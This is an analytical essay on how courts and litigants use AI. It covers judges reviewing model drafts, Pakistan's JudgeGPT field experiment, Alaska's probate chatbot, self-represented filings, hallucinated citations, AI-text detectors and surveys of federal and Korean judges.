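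Highlighting alone cut the average time by about 30 percent, from 1,338 seconds to 941. The summary alone made no difference, and adding it to the highlighting reduced the time saved. All four groups answered 85 to 88 percent of the factual questions correctly, and the help didn't change their views of whether the plaintiff should win. The highlighting probably helped because the students still had to read the complaint to answer the questions, and a summary couldn't replace that reading.

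This is encouraging about speed, but Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both judged fit to publish, which was 58 of the 100 they considered. The students therefore never saw the kind of summary that a reviewer is supposed to catch.

The reviewers in the Los Angeles experiment did face real errors, but they were students answering narrow questions. A more direct test would give sitting judges full draft judgments with planted errors, including omissions, and count how many errors the judges caught and how many correct passages they made worse.

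### Judges who ignore the machine

Judges have much longer experience with risk scores than with language models. Courts use these scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date, in decisions about bail and sentencing. Nielsen and colleagues reviewed the research on risk scores and found that judges often don't defer to them at all.

A 2019 analysis by Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies covering more than 1.4 million people. It initially suggested that risk scores slightly reduced detention, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after they excluded studies with a high risk of bias. An earlier study estimated that about half of the practitioners required to use such tools complied only formally, often making decisions inconsistent with the scores.

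Virginia gave its judges risk scores, hoping to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac's 2021 study found that the scores affected sentences, but judges were more lenient than the scores implied toward young defendants and less lenient toward Black defendants. The overall incarceration rate didn't fall. By contrast, Sloan and colleagues found that risk scores in Travis County, Texas, reduced detention before trial without widening racial gaps.

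Two randomized trials of a widely used bail score also had mixed results. In Dane County, Wisconsin, early results showed little effect on judges' decisions. In Polk County, Iowa, the score led to more lenient decisions in some cases and harsher ones in others, without a matching change in reoffending.

These studies are evidence that judges won't simply obey a computer. They also show that overriding a computer's recommendation doesn't necessarily improve the decision. A court in Virginia could have cited frequent overrides as proof of independent judgment, even though the overrides worked against Black defendants.

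It is less clear how much this applies to language models. A risk score is only a number, so a judge can ignore it without doing extra work. If she rejects a model's draft judgment, she has to write the text herself, which may take an afternoon. That gives her a reason to accept the draft that she did not have with the score.

### A national experiment in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the first large field experiment with a language model in a national court system. The experiment included 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, so its courts have a strong reason to want help.

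The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family and searches 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes. Its footnotes link to the passages it retrieves. Running it cost an average of $2.73 a month per registered user, not counting labor.

They randomly assigned the judges to three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in court work |
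| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

Each course had six lectures with assignments and a final project. In the targeted course, judges practiced research, summarizing and drafting with JudgeGPT, and repeatedly checked its answers against the sources. The general course covered AI's biases and limits but didn't teach judges how to use JudgeGPT.

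After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had logged in to JudgeGPT nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts. Those with general training had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. Support for using AI in judicial work rose by about the same amount in both groups, even though only the targeted training included lessons on checking JudgeGPT's answers.

About 55 percent of the judges in the control group said they used GPT or another AI system in their work at least once or twice a week. The experiment therefore measures the effect of JudgeGPT and the accompanying training in courts where many judges already used something similar. The number of active JudgeGPT users later fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026.

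**Cases decided.** Court statistics were available only by district, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had received targeted training in March 2024. They estimate that a district with 20 percent of its judges trained resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with none trained, a gain of 6.3 percent over the average. The judges did not report working longer hours.

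This estimate is less certain than the results on use. The researchers randomized judges, not districts, and had only one year of court statistics after the training began. Case closures across Pakistan rose by half that year, from 3.3 million to almost 5 million, so they had to detect a small effect within a much larger change. Their comparison removes changes common to all districts, and the estimate stayed positive when they left out each region in turn.

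The summary statistics also give the "share" of trained judges an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, without explaining how a share can exceed 1. This may be a labeling mistake in the table. But if the main calculation used those values, a few districts could have had far too much influence on the result, and the 6.3 percent figure would be wrong.

**Quality.** Appeals averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, and fell by less than 1 percent in a district with a 20 percent share of trained judges. The evidence for any fall is weak, but there was no sign of a rise. These were appeals within the district courts, and it will take years to see how often higher courts reverse the decisions. Appeals are also a poor way to detect omissions, because a losing party who doesn't know about an exception has no reason to appeal over it.

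The researchers also collected judgments that participants wrote before and after the courses. AI-detection software classified about 15 percent of the control group's text as AI-generated, and the estimated share was 8.5 percentage points higher for judges who used JudgeGPT after targeted training. The length and readability of their judgments did not change significantly.

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded quality by comparing earlier and later judgments by the same judge for clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. It rated the later judgment higher in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges with targeted training, against 42 percent for the control group. This analysis covered only 259 judges, and the difference was significant only at the loosest conventional level. A stricter test for this kind of analysis could not rule out zero effect (p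 = 0.194).

Two Pakistani lawyers checked the grading by comparing 90 pairs of judgments without knowing which came first. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the model 70.6 percent of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73 percent).

That is a useful check on the grader, but both the model and the lawyers saw only the judgments, with no witness statements or briefs to compare them with. A judgment can be clear and well organized even if it leaves out an important witness. Volokh's panel of retired judges has the same problem. Judges would expect a chatbot to make their judgments clearer, so the grades could rise even if the number of wrong decisions stayed the same.

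**Reliance.** Mehmood and colleagues did not report how often JudgeGPT gave wrong answers or how often judges accepted them. The closest evidence they give is from chat logs, which they used a model to classify. In nearly 60 percent of prompts, judges asked for information about the law. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided what to say and wanted help writing it.

Another fifth handed over more of the judge's work, such as choosing the result or writing the reasons with little guidance. One judge described two brothers' dispute over a family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Compared with general training, targeted training shifted use toward improving text and summarizing documents, and away from open legal questions, where errors are harder to check.

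This shift is probably good, but the classifier analyzed only the judges' prompts. A judge who asks which brother should win may reject the answer after careful thought, while one who asks an ordinary question about procedure may copy a false rule into her judgment. To measure over-reliance, the researchers could ask lawyers to mark the errors in a sample of JudgeGPT's answers and then look for those errors in the judgments. The experiment supports training judges before giving them a chatbot, but without such a check it can't show how well they review what the chatbot writes.

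### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many rules nevertheless rely on human review to correct a machine's errors. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act names automation bias as a risk of high-risk systems and uses human oversight to address it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that such rules can do harm.

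He argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight the rules expect of them, and that the rules still make faulty tools easier to adopt, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the human reviewer. In his view, the rules give a false sense of security and let the agency avoid responsibility for the harm its tool causes. In the invented example, a court could defend a model that makes 5 errors in 100 cases by promising that a judge reviews every draft, even though the review raises the number of errors to 5.4.

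Experiments support the second step. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 people rated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. People considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a human. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, the overall gap disappeared, even if the human barely scrutinized the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among some others. A court can therefore gain much of the public's trust by adding a human reviewer, even if the reviewer catches no errors.

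Courts without these tools also make errors that nobody catches, which is the best reply to Green. The Los Angeles court approved all 92 sampled requests, including the six it should have rejected. Excluding the model would not have helped those six debtors. The students who reviewed the assistant's work were more accurate than students working alone, so human review of a fallible tool can improve on the existing system. People can also check a quoted payment date against the file quickly and well.

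This is a strong response for default judgments, where researchers could establish the correct answers and measure what the reviewers did. It is much weaker for a full judgment, where a reviewer would have to check the quotes and also look for missing arguments and evidence. Green's objection still applies to a court that requires judges to review such drafts but has never measured how many errors they catch.

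## Explaining law to people without lawyers

Court rules can require a judge to review a model's draft, but a tenant without a lawyer who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice may have no one else to check the answer. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that panelists at a Stanford conference in April 2026 described courts where three-quarters of litigants appear without a lawyer. The proposal is for a model to give these people some of the help a lawyer would, by explaining a rule in plain words and applying it to their facts, at almost no cost to them.

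### Legal information and legal advice

American courts distinguish legal information, meaning general statements about law and procedure, from legal advice, which tells a particular person what to do. Court staff may give information, but generally only lawyers may give advice. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page applies this distinction to a chatbot for probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. AVA explains procedures and identifies useful forms, but it won't tell users what to do in their case, predict the outcome or review a form they have filled out.

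The line is harder to maintain in conversation. Suppose an eviction law reads: "A landlord may end a tenancy for unpaid rent by giving 14 days' written notice. The tenant may keep the home by paying in full within that time. If the landlord mails the notice, the time runs from the third day after mailing." A tenant has a notice dated June 1. On June 16, having just borrowed the money, she asks a chatbot whether she can still pay and keep her home.

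A model can explain the law without knowing anything about a tenant, but when it tells her that the 14 days ended on June 15 and she is a day late, it is applying the law to her case. That answer is correct if the landlord handed her the notice on June 1. If he mailed it that day, the period runs from June 4 to June 18 and she has two days left. She didn't mention that the notice came by mail because she didn't know it mattered.

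A lawyer would ask how the notice arrived, and a model might too, but a high score on a legal benchmark is little evidence that it will. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that benchmark scores can give people without lawyers too much confidence in a model, because these people present their problems very differently from lawyers and lack procedural knowledge.

The distinction between information and advice has also reached the courts. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, accusing it of practicing law without a license. Nippon Life said a woman had brought frivolous legal actions against it on bad advice from ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever" (Kaste, 2026, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*).

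### How often the answers are right

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) notes that GPT-4 scored about 297 on a simulated bar exam, enough to pass in every American jurisdiction. But unlike the tenant's question, an exam question includes the facts needed to answer it.

In 2024, Stanford researchers led by Varun Magesh found that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time, despite using retrieval. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites these rates, but they describe products from two years ago.

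In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The hallucination rate fell from around 25 percent for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 percent for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These are minimum rates because they exclude citations to real cases that don't support the argument.

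A rate of 6.57 percent per citation is worse than it sounds, because one filing contains many citations. If errors are independent, the chance that a document with ten citations contains at least one invented or mismatched case is:

1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹⁰ ≈ 0.49

For the best GPT-4o model, the same calculation gives about 12 percent. If errors cluster in certain documents, fewer documents will contain one. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so a reader has more to check. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, and its successors may well do better, but the rise after 2024 shows that newer free models aren't always safer.

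Another model could check the citations. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real appeal briefs into which they had inserted errors. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search legal databases, caught 84.4 percent of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct (the precision), was only 55.0 percent. Together the two figures imply a precision of:

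0.55 × 0.844 / (2 × 0.844 − 0.55) ≈ 0.41

About six in ten warnings were false alarms. A lawyer can dismiss one by opening the case, but a self-represented litigant might believe the warning and delete her best precedent.

The agent did best on the crudest errors. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, reports that it caught every nonexistent case but often missed wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. People without lawyers also face gaps in free databases, since many opinions are available only through commercial services such as Westlaw. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for such checks from the nonprofit Free Law Project. The tenant could use one to find out whether a case exists, but deciding whether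 the case helps her is much harder.

### Whose advice people prefer

People without legal training may not want to check a model's answer. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) compared legal advice from a language model with advice from lawyers in three experiments. In the first two, participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers'. In the third, participants distinguished the model's advice from the lawyers' better than chance, but made many mistakes.

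The preference may have more to do with style than substance. The researchers did not match the advice for length or complexity, and lawyers don't usually answer a legal problem in one paragraph. The model's advantage could be larger in real life, because it answered almost instantly while some of the lawyers took days or weeks. But people's willingness to act on advice does not show whether it was correct. The tenant would probably find "you are one day late" clearer than a lawyer's "it depends how the notice was served," but only the lawyer's answer would lead her to look for the envelope.

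These experiments used an older model, and people have since had two more years to get used to chatbots. The finding still matters for any plan that relies on users to be skeptical. If people can't reliably recognize a model's advice and tend to prefer it, a warning that the chatbot may make mistakes gives them little protection.

### Alaska's probate assistant

A court can reduce the risk by limiting what its chatbot covers. Alaska's court system started its chatbot, AVA, as a cheaper version of its family law helpline, where staff explain procedure to callers for free. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) reports that the project was planned for three months but took well over 15.

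The developers of AVA, the Alaska court system's chatbot, had trouble with hallucinations whichever model they used. AVA was supposed to use only the court's own material, which, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, Alaska's legal team had turned into prepared questions and answers. But when testers asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, even though the state has no law school. The developers also removed AVA's condolences because grieving testers were tired of hearing them. British Columbia's legal chatbot, Beagle Plus, gave better answers after its developers improved its retrieval and had people with legal training review its work.

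The team wrote 91 test questions about probate, such as which form transfers a dead relative's car. Reviewing every answer took staff too long, so they cut the list to 16, keeping some questions that AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones and some basic ones that users were likely to ask. The shorter list is a sensible way to check that old mistakes haven't returned after an update, but 16 questions are too few to establish that a chatbot is safe. Even if a model answered 16 randomly chosen questions correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 17 percent, because a model that fails 17 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score (0.83¹⁶). A perfect score on 91 such questions would lower that upper limit to about 3 percent.

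Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said the project needed to be "100% accurate" because people could be harmed by acting on a wrong or incomplete answer. The court no longer expects the chatbot to match its human staff. It released the chatbot, called AVA, in January 2026, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. Each answer links to the court web pages it relies on, and the court keeps transcripts for review.

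The links let users check what AVA tells them, and its refusal to apply the law protects them from a wrong prediction. But users must then apply the law themselves, which is the hardest step and one they are poorly equipped to take. If the tenant's court had a similar chatbot, it would explain the 14 days and perhaps the rule about mail, then decline to say whether she was late. She could then simply ask ChatGPT. One of AVA's set-ups cost about 11 cents for 20 questions, so the main cost of a court-run chatbot is the staff time needed to test it.

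### More cases without lawyers

Many people already use general chatbots in their legal cases, and the clearest sign is in the US federal courts. Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, the share with a self-represented litigant stayed near 11 percent. It then rose to 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, while the number of cases with lawyers on both sides hardly changed.

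| Self-represented cases | Before AI chatbots | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of civil filings | about 11% | 16.8% |
| Cases a year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Docket entries per case, first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Dismissed by a judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

The last four rows cover only cases that ended within 180 days, and their right-hand figures are averages for the whole period since late 2022.

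Docket entries are the motions, responses, orders and other items in a case's official record. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than the earlier average, because there were more of these cases and each had more entries. Cases still took about as long to finish as before. Entries in cases with lawyers also rose, by 23 percent, so self-represented people aren't the only source of the extra work.

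The rise was concentrated in types of case that people had often handled without a lawyer before, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and was almost absent from complex fields such as patents. One would expect this pattern if chatbots made documents easier to write, but Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. One is that household debt has grown, and people who can't pay their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. The other is that federal agencies cut back their enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which left people to bring their own cases. The debt explanation fits the data poorly. Debtors who get sued are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly, while the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled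 from its 2015 to 2022 average. The enforcement explanation is more plausible, because weaker enforcement would lead more people to sue and the largest jump came in 2025. But the share had already reached 14.5 percent in 2024, so the 2025 cutbacks can't explain the whole rise.

The response's objection to calling these cases a burden is better supported. More people reached a settlement, and a smaller share lost outright. If chatbots had mainly attracted hopeless claims, results should have clearly worsened.

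To compare complaints that seemed AI-written with the rest, Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, scored each complaint on three features common in AI text: even sentence lengths, certain words and a varied vocabulary. After subtracting the share that would have scored highly before ChatGPT, he estimated that 13.9 percent of recent complaints written without a court form showed signs of AI. The study covered civil rights cases and a broad category of other cases under federal statutes.

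The flagged complaints contained 37 percent more legal citations per thousand words than the unflagged ones. Courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged complaints, compared with 53.6 percent of the others, and more of the flagged cases ended before the defendant answered. *The New Pro Se* found no significant difference in how often plaintiffs won. Plaintiffs in flagged cases were also more likely to be first-time filers (79.4 percent versus 70.2 percent), which is evidence against the idea that a few habitual litigants are using chatbots to sue more often.

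These results are consistent with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes were nearly stable. If about one complaint in seven is AI-written and such complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher, the overall rate rises by only about one point. People with weak claims may be more likely to use a chatbot because no lawyer would take them on, so the gap doesn't show that chatbots ruin good cases. The comparison also leaves out pending cases, some of which may do better. The results do show that a complaint full of citations can still fail early, which a first-time filer may not realize.

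*How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Judge Braswell and many of her colleagues find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, even if there are more of them.

### What text detectors can measure

To test whether AI was behind the rise, Shah and Levy randomly sampled 200 federal complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1.0 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18.0 percent in early 2026. The 18 percent covers complaints by lawyers as well as by self-represented people. The archive underrepresents people without lawyers, so if they use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher.

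The Georgetown response objects that the benchmark behind Pangram's reputation didn't include legal text, and that detectors often flag writing by non-native English speakers. The 800 older complaints largely answer the first objection on false alarms, but they don't settle the second, because the sample contains relatively few self-represented people and so perhaps few non-native speakers. They also don't show how much AI text the detector missed.

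Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, up from almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same 2026 complaints, depending on its settings. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* adds that San Francisco's share was also above a third, and that the figures exclude debt collection cases.

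The range is so wide because a detector gives each text a score and the user has to choose the score that counts as AI. Suppose AI wrote 40 of 100 complaints. A loose setting catches 90 percent of AI texts but also flags 10 percent of human ones, so it flags 36 + 6 = 42 complaints. A strict setting catches half the AI texts and flags no human ones, so it flags 20. A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the totals:

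(42 − 10) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 40 and (20 − 0) / (0.5 − 0) = 40

Both settings now give the right answer. Measuring the error rates is difficult because it requires texts whose origin is certain. The Stanford researchers used filings in which courts had found invented citations as known AI texts, and filings from before ChatGPT as known human ones. They then estimated how many recent complaints resembled the first group more than the second.

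This is a much better basis for an estimate than a detector's default setting. The estimate may still miss careful users, because the known AI texts come from people who hadn't checked their citations, and someone who rewrites a model's draft will leave fewer traces. The correction also works only for a large group of filings. In the example, the loose setting wrongly flags six human writers, and the corrected total of 40 doesn't show which six. A judge who penalized individual litigants because a detector flagged them could therefore punish people who wrote every word themselves.

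### Invented citations

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin started a database of hallucinations in court cases in April 2025. By November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database generally includes only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Nobody knows how many invented citations courts have missed. Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, though lawyers, prosecutors and even judges have also made the mistake.

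Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Liu and colleagues wrote in June that the problem was still growing, but they plotted a cumulative total, which can't fall.

Part of the decline may come from delays in recording cases. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, subtracting all four from 2,334 leaves 944 cases from before 2026, and adding the first quarter brings the total to 1,406 by the end of March. Kaste reported just over 1,200 in early April, so Charlotin seems to have found about 200 later. The third-quarter figure may grow in the same way, which makes the trend encouraging but not yet certain. Even if invented cases are declining, other errors could still be increasing,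 such as citing real cases that don't say what the filing claims.

The consequences can be worse for people without lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, two New York lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The same month, June 2023, a self-represented plaintiff in Maine cited two invented cases in a suit against a mortgage company. According to the database, the court dismissed the complaint and ordered the plaintiff to pay the other side's fees and costs. Some courts now require people to disclose their use of AI, which helps judges know where to look for errors but doesn't help plaintiffs find them before filing.

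### Access gained and harm done

The best evidence of a benefit is that settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900 among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Dismissals in the same group also rose, from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. If chatbots brought in many of these plaintiffs, several hundred more people a quarter may be getting something from a dispute they would otherwise have dropped. But more than a thousand others a quarter paid a $405 filing fee (unless the court waived it) and had their cases dismissed, and the people they sued had to respond. The court data don't show what the settlements were worth, so it is hard to say whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

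It isn't clear that the poorest people have gained most. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent after ChatGPT's release. Federal court records also miss most evictions. State and local courts hear those, and more than 90 percent of American cases overall, but nobody has measured whether chatbots change the results there. Court records also leave out people who asked a chatbot and never went to court, whether they rightly dropped a bad claim or gave up a good one because they believed a wrong answer. A trial that gave a chatbot to some tenants but not others, and compared how many in each group kept their homes, would be more informative than another count of filings.

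People who can't get a lawyer often have no other help than a chatbot, so an imperfect answer can still be worth having. The harm an error does depends on its direction. If the model wrongly tells the tenant that she still has time to pay, she pays rent that she owed anyway. If it wrongly tells her that she is too late, she may give up a home she could have kept. An accuracy score counts both errors equally. Developers should test whether the model asks how the notice arrived and, if she doesn't know, whether it tells her to offer the rent today and call the court.

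## Use and errors inside courts

Judges are supposed to catch the invented cases that lawyers and self-represented litigants file. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) calls judges "AI firewalls" for this reason. But judges and their clerks now use the same tools, and in July 2025 two American federal judges had to withdraw rulings that contained such errors. How much this should worry anyone depends on how many judges use AI and what they use it for.

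### A random sample of federal judges

The best figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). One of the researchers is Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who compared Merlin's draft with his own opinion. From a list of 1,738 active federal judges, the researchers randomly picked 502, about 29 percent of each type (bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals). They emailed each one a five-minute survey in December 2025, and 112 replied. The table groups those 112 judges by how often they used their most-used AI tool.

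| Use of AI in judicial work | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Daily or weekly | 22.4% |
| Monthly | 19.6% |
| Rarely | 19.6% |
| Never | 38.4% |

More than 60 percent of respondents had used AI in their work, but nearly a third of those users said they used it "rarely." They preferred products made for lawyers. About 38 percent had used the AI features of the legal database Westlaw, while 29 percent had used ChatGPT, and nobody used ChatGPT daily. This preference probably prevents some invented citations, since legal products usually retrieve documents to base their answers on.

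The survey also asked what judges used AI for:

| Task | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Judges mostly reported using AI for research, which is one of the easier uses to check. Of the 110 judges who answered the question, two (1.8 percent) ticked "make decisions," which could mean anything from settling a scheduling question to deciding the outcome of a case.

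The share of judges who use AI is 62 percent or 49 percent, depending on the question. Only 38 percent said they never used any of the listed tools, but 51 percent chose "I don't use AI in my work" when asked about tasks. Fifteen of the judges who chose that answer had reported using a tool, three of them every week. Jaitley and colleagues deliberately did not define AI, and a judge who reads the automatic answer at the top of a Westlaw search may not think of it as AI. One judge wrote about looking at Gemini when it pops up in a Google search.

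### The judges who didn't answer

Chance alone makes these figures imprecise. If half of all judges would answer a question in a certain way, the standard error for a random sample of 112 is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 112) ≈ 0.047

The usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 times as large, or 9.3 percentage points. It shrinks a little because the sample is a noticeable part of a small population:

9.3 × √((1738 − 112) / (1738 − 1)) ≈ 9.0

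That is tolerable for a first survey. However, the formula assumes that the 112 judges who answered are a random sample, and they aren't. The survey went to a random sample of 502 judges, but 390 of them chose not to answer, and their reasons may have been related to AI.

Of the judges who replied, 69 had used AI and 43 had not. If none of the 390 who didn't reply had ever used it, the true share of users among all 502 would be 14 percent. If all of them had, it would be 91 percent. Neither extreme is believable, but if the judges who didn't reply use AI at half the rate of those who did, the share falls from 62 percent to 38 percent. Surveying all 1,738 judges with the same response rate would cut the margin of error to about 4 points, but it would not correct for differences between judges who reply and those who don't.

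The main concern is that the judges who replied may differ from others of the same type. Only six appeals judges replied, and the totals imply that all six had used at least one of the tools. That may be chance, or appeals judges with no interest in AI may have deleted the email. Differences in response rates between types matter less: a third of the bankruptcy judges replied, compared with 12 percent of the appeals judges, but weighting each type by its true number only raises the share of users from 62 to 63 percent.

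The bias could also run the other way. The survey went out less than two months after two federal judges had explained their AI errors in letters meant for the Senate, so judges may have been reluctant to admit to drafting with a chatbot, even in confidence. One respondent would have considered resigning over a published opinion with hallucinated citations. The figure for drafting is the least certain. Even if every judge had answered honestly and the sample were random, two out of 110 would be consistent with a true share of between 0.2 and about 6 percent, or between four and roughly 110 federal judges.

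### What judges know about their own chambers

Clerks and other staff do much of a judge's research and drafting. Of the judges surveyed, 40 percent said their staff used AI for legal research, and 45 percent said their staff didn't use AI at all. Jaitley and colleagues warn that these reports are second-hand, and several respondents indicated that they didn't know whether or how their staff used AI.

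About a third of the judges permitted their staff to use AI, 20 percent formally banned it, 18 percent discouraged it without banning it, and 24 percent had no official policy. Nearly half of the judges said their court administration hadn't offered any training, and 16 percent weren't sure. When courts offered training, three out of four judges attended.

The survey includes two accounts of AI errors in chambers. A law clerk finished a memo for her judge and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write one on the same question. The AI memo cited fake cases. Like Rodriguez, she had done the work herself first, so she was well placed to see what was wrong. In the second account, which is second-hand, a judge had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified. An invented witness may be harder to catch than an invented case, because anyone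 can search for a case by name, but ruling out a witness means going back to the transcript that the summary was supposed to replace.

Interviews show more about how judges think about AI, though they can't establish how common any use is. West Virginia University's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority* describes interviews with 13 state and federal judges. Some used AI to summarize long documents, organize case materials, write speeches or prepare questions for oral argument. All 13 worried about hallucinations and insisted that humans must make the decisions. Some pointed out that checking the output can use up the time saved. The project is a joint effort of the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells Westlaw, so it isn't entirely disinterested. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, based on focus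 groups with 12 British judges, including five Supreme Court justices, begins by noting that researchers know little about whether such tools fit judges' everyday work.

The judges are surely sincere in insisting on control, but they are describing what they intend to do. One judge in the federal survey, more candid about the difficulty, worried about glossing over a nuance "that I would have caught if I did the work myself" even when editing the work of human staff, and thought the risk was greater with AI. No policy on who makes the decision will prevent that kind of omission.

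### False precedents in South Korea

In October 2026, South Korea's Supreme Court surveyed judges who handle civil, family and administrative cases, and about 80 percent had come across false or nonexistent precedents in material from outside the court. According to IANS's *About 80 pct of Korean judges encounter AI-generated fake legal precedents* (2026), 196 judges had seen citations to precedents that didn't exist, 159 had seen false ones, and 41 had seen false or nonexistent laws and regulations. Nearly 92 percent wanted formal measures, such as fines, a duty to verify citations, or discipline for lawyers who repeatedly cite false material.

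The same English report almost certainly contains a translation error where it states that 164 judges said they had cited false precedents themselves. It also states that 136 judges, or 57.6 percent, said that lawyers had cited them, which implies that 236 judges answered this question. The question was probably about who had filed the false citations, the parties themselves or their lawyers. 이데일리's *판사 10명 중 8명 “AI가 지어낸 가짜 판례 받아봤다”* (2026), a Korean newspaper report whose headline means that eight in ten judges have received fake precedents made up by AI, supports this reading. It says that such citations appeared in filings by the parties themselves and, quite often, by lawyers. So 164 judges, about 69 percent of the 236, had probably seen them in filings from people acting for themselves, and the survey gives no evidence that Korean judges cite invented cases.

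IANS reports that the court surveyed 360 judges, but the 196 who had seen a false precedent are 80.7 percent of 243, so the percentages leave out about 117 judges. If none of them had seen a false precedent, the share would be 54 percent.

Even if 81 percent is right, it says little about how many filings are bad, because a judge who has seen one false citation counts the same as a judge who has seen fifty. Suppose each judge has read 500 filings since chatbots became common, and one filing in 300 contains an invented case. The share of judges who have seen at least one would be:

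1 − (299/300)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.81

An error in a third of one percent of filings would be enough to produce the result. That rate is still a nuisance for the courts, which have to look up the case each time, but it is far below the four fifths that a reader might assume to be false.

### Looking for AI in the opinions themselves

Judges may not remember or admit using AI, so researchers may want to run their published opinions through an AI detector. The Pakistani experiment did this with some success because it had a control group. If the detector mistakes some stiff judicial prose for AI writing, it should do so in both groups, so comparing them largely removes the error.

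American opinions have no such control group. A researcher could compare a judge's recent opinions with those from before ChatGPT, but many clerks stay for only a year or two, so a change of style may come from a new clerk.

The complaints in California made the detectors' error rates obvious, and those errors do more damage when AI-drafted opinions are rare. Imagine 1,000 opinions, of which AI drafted 20, roughly the share that the federal survey suggests. A good detector that catches 80 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human text would flag 16 of the 20 and about 10 of the other 980. A judge or clerk would have written every word of more than a third of the flagged opinions.

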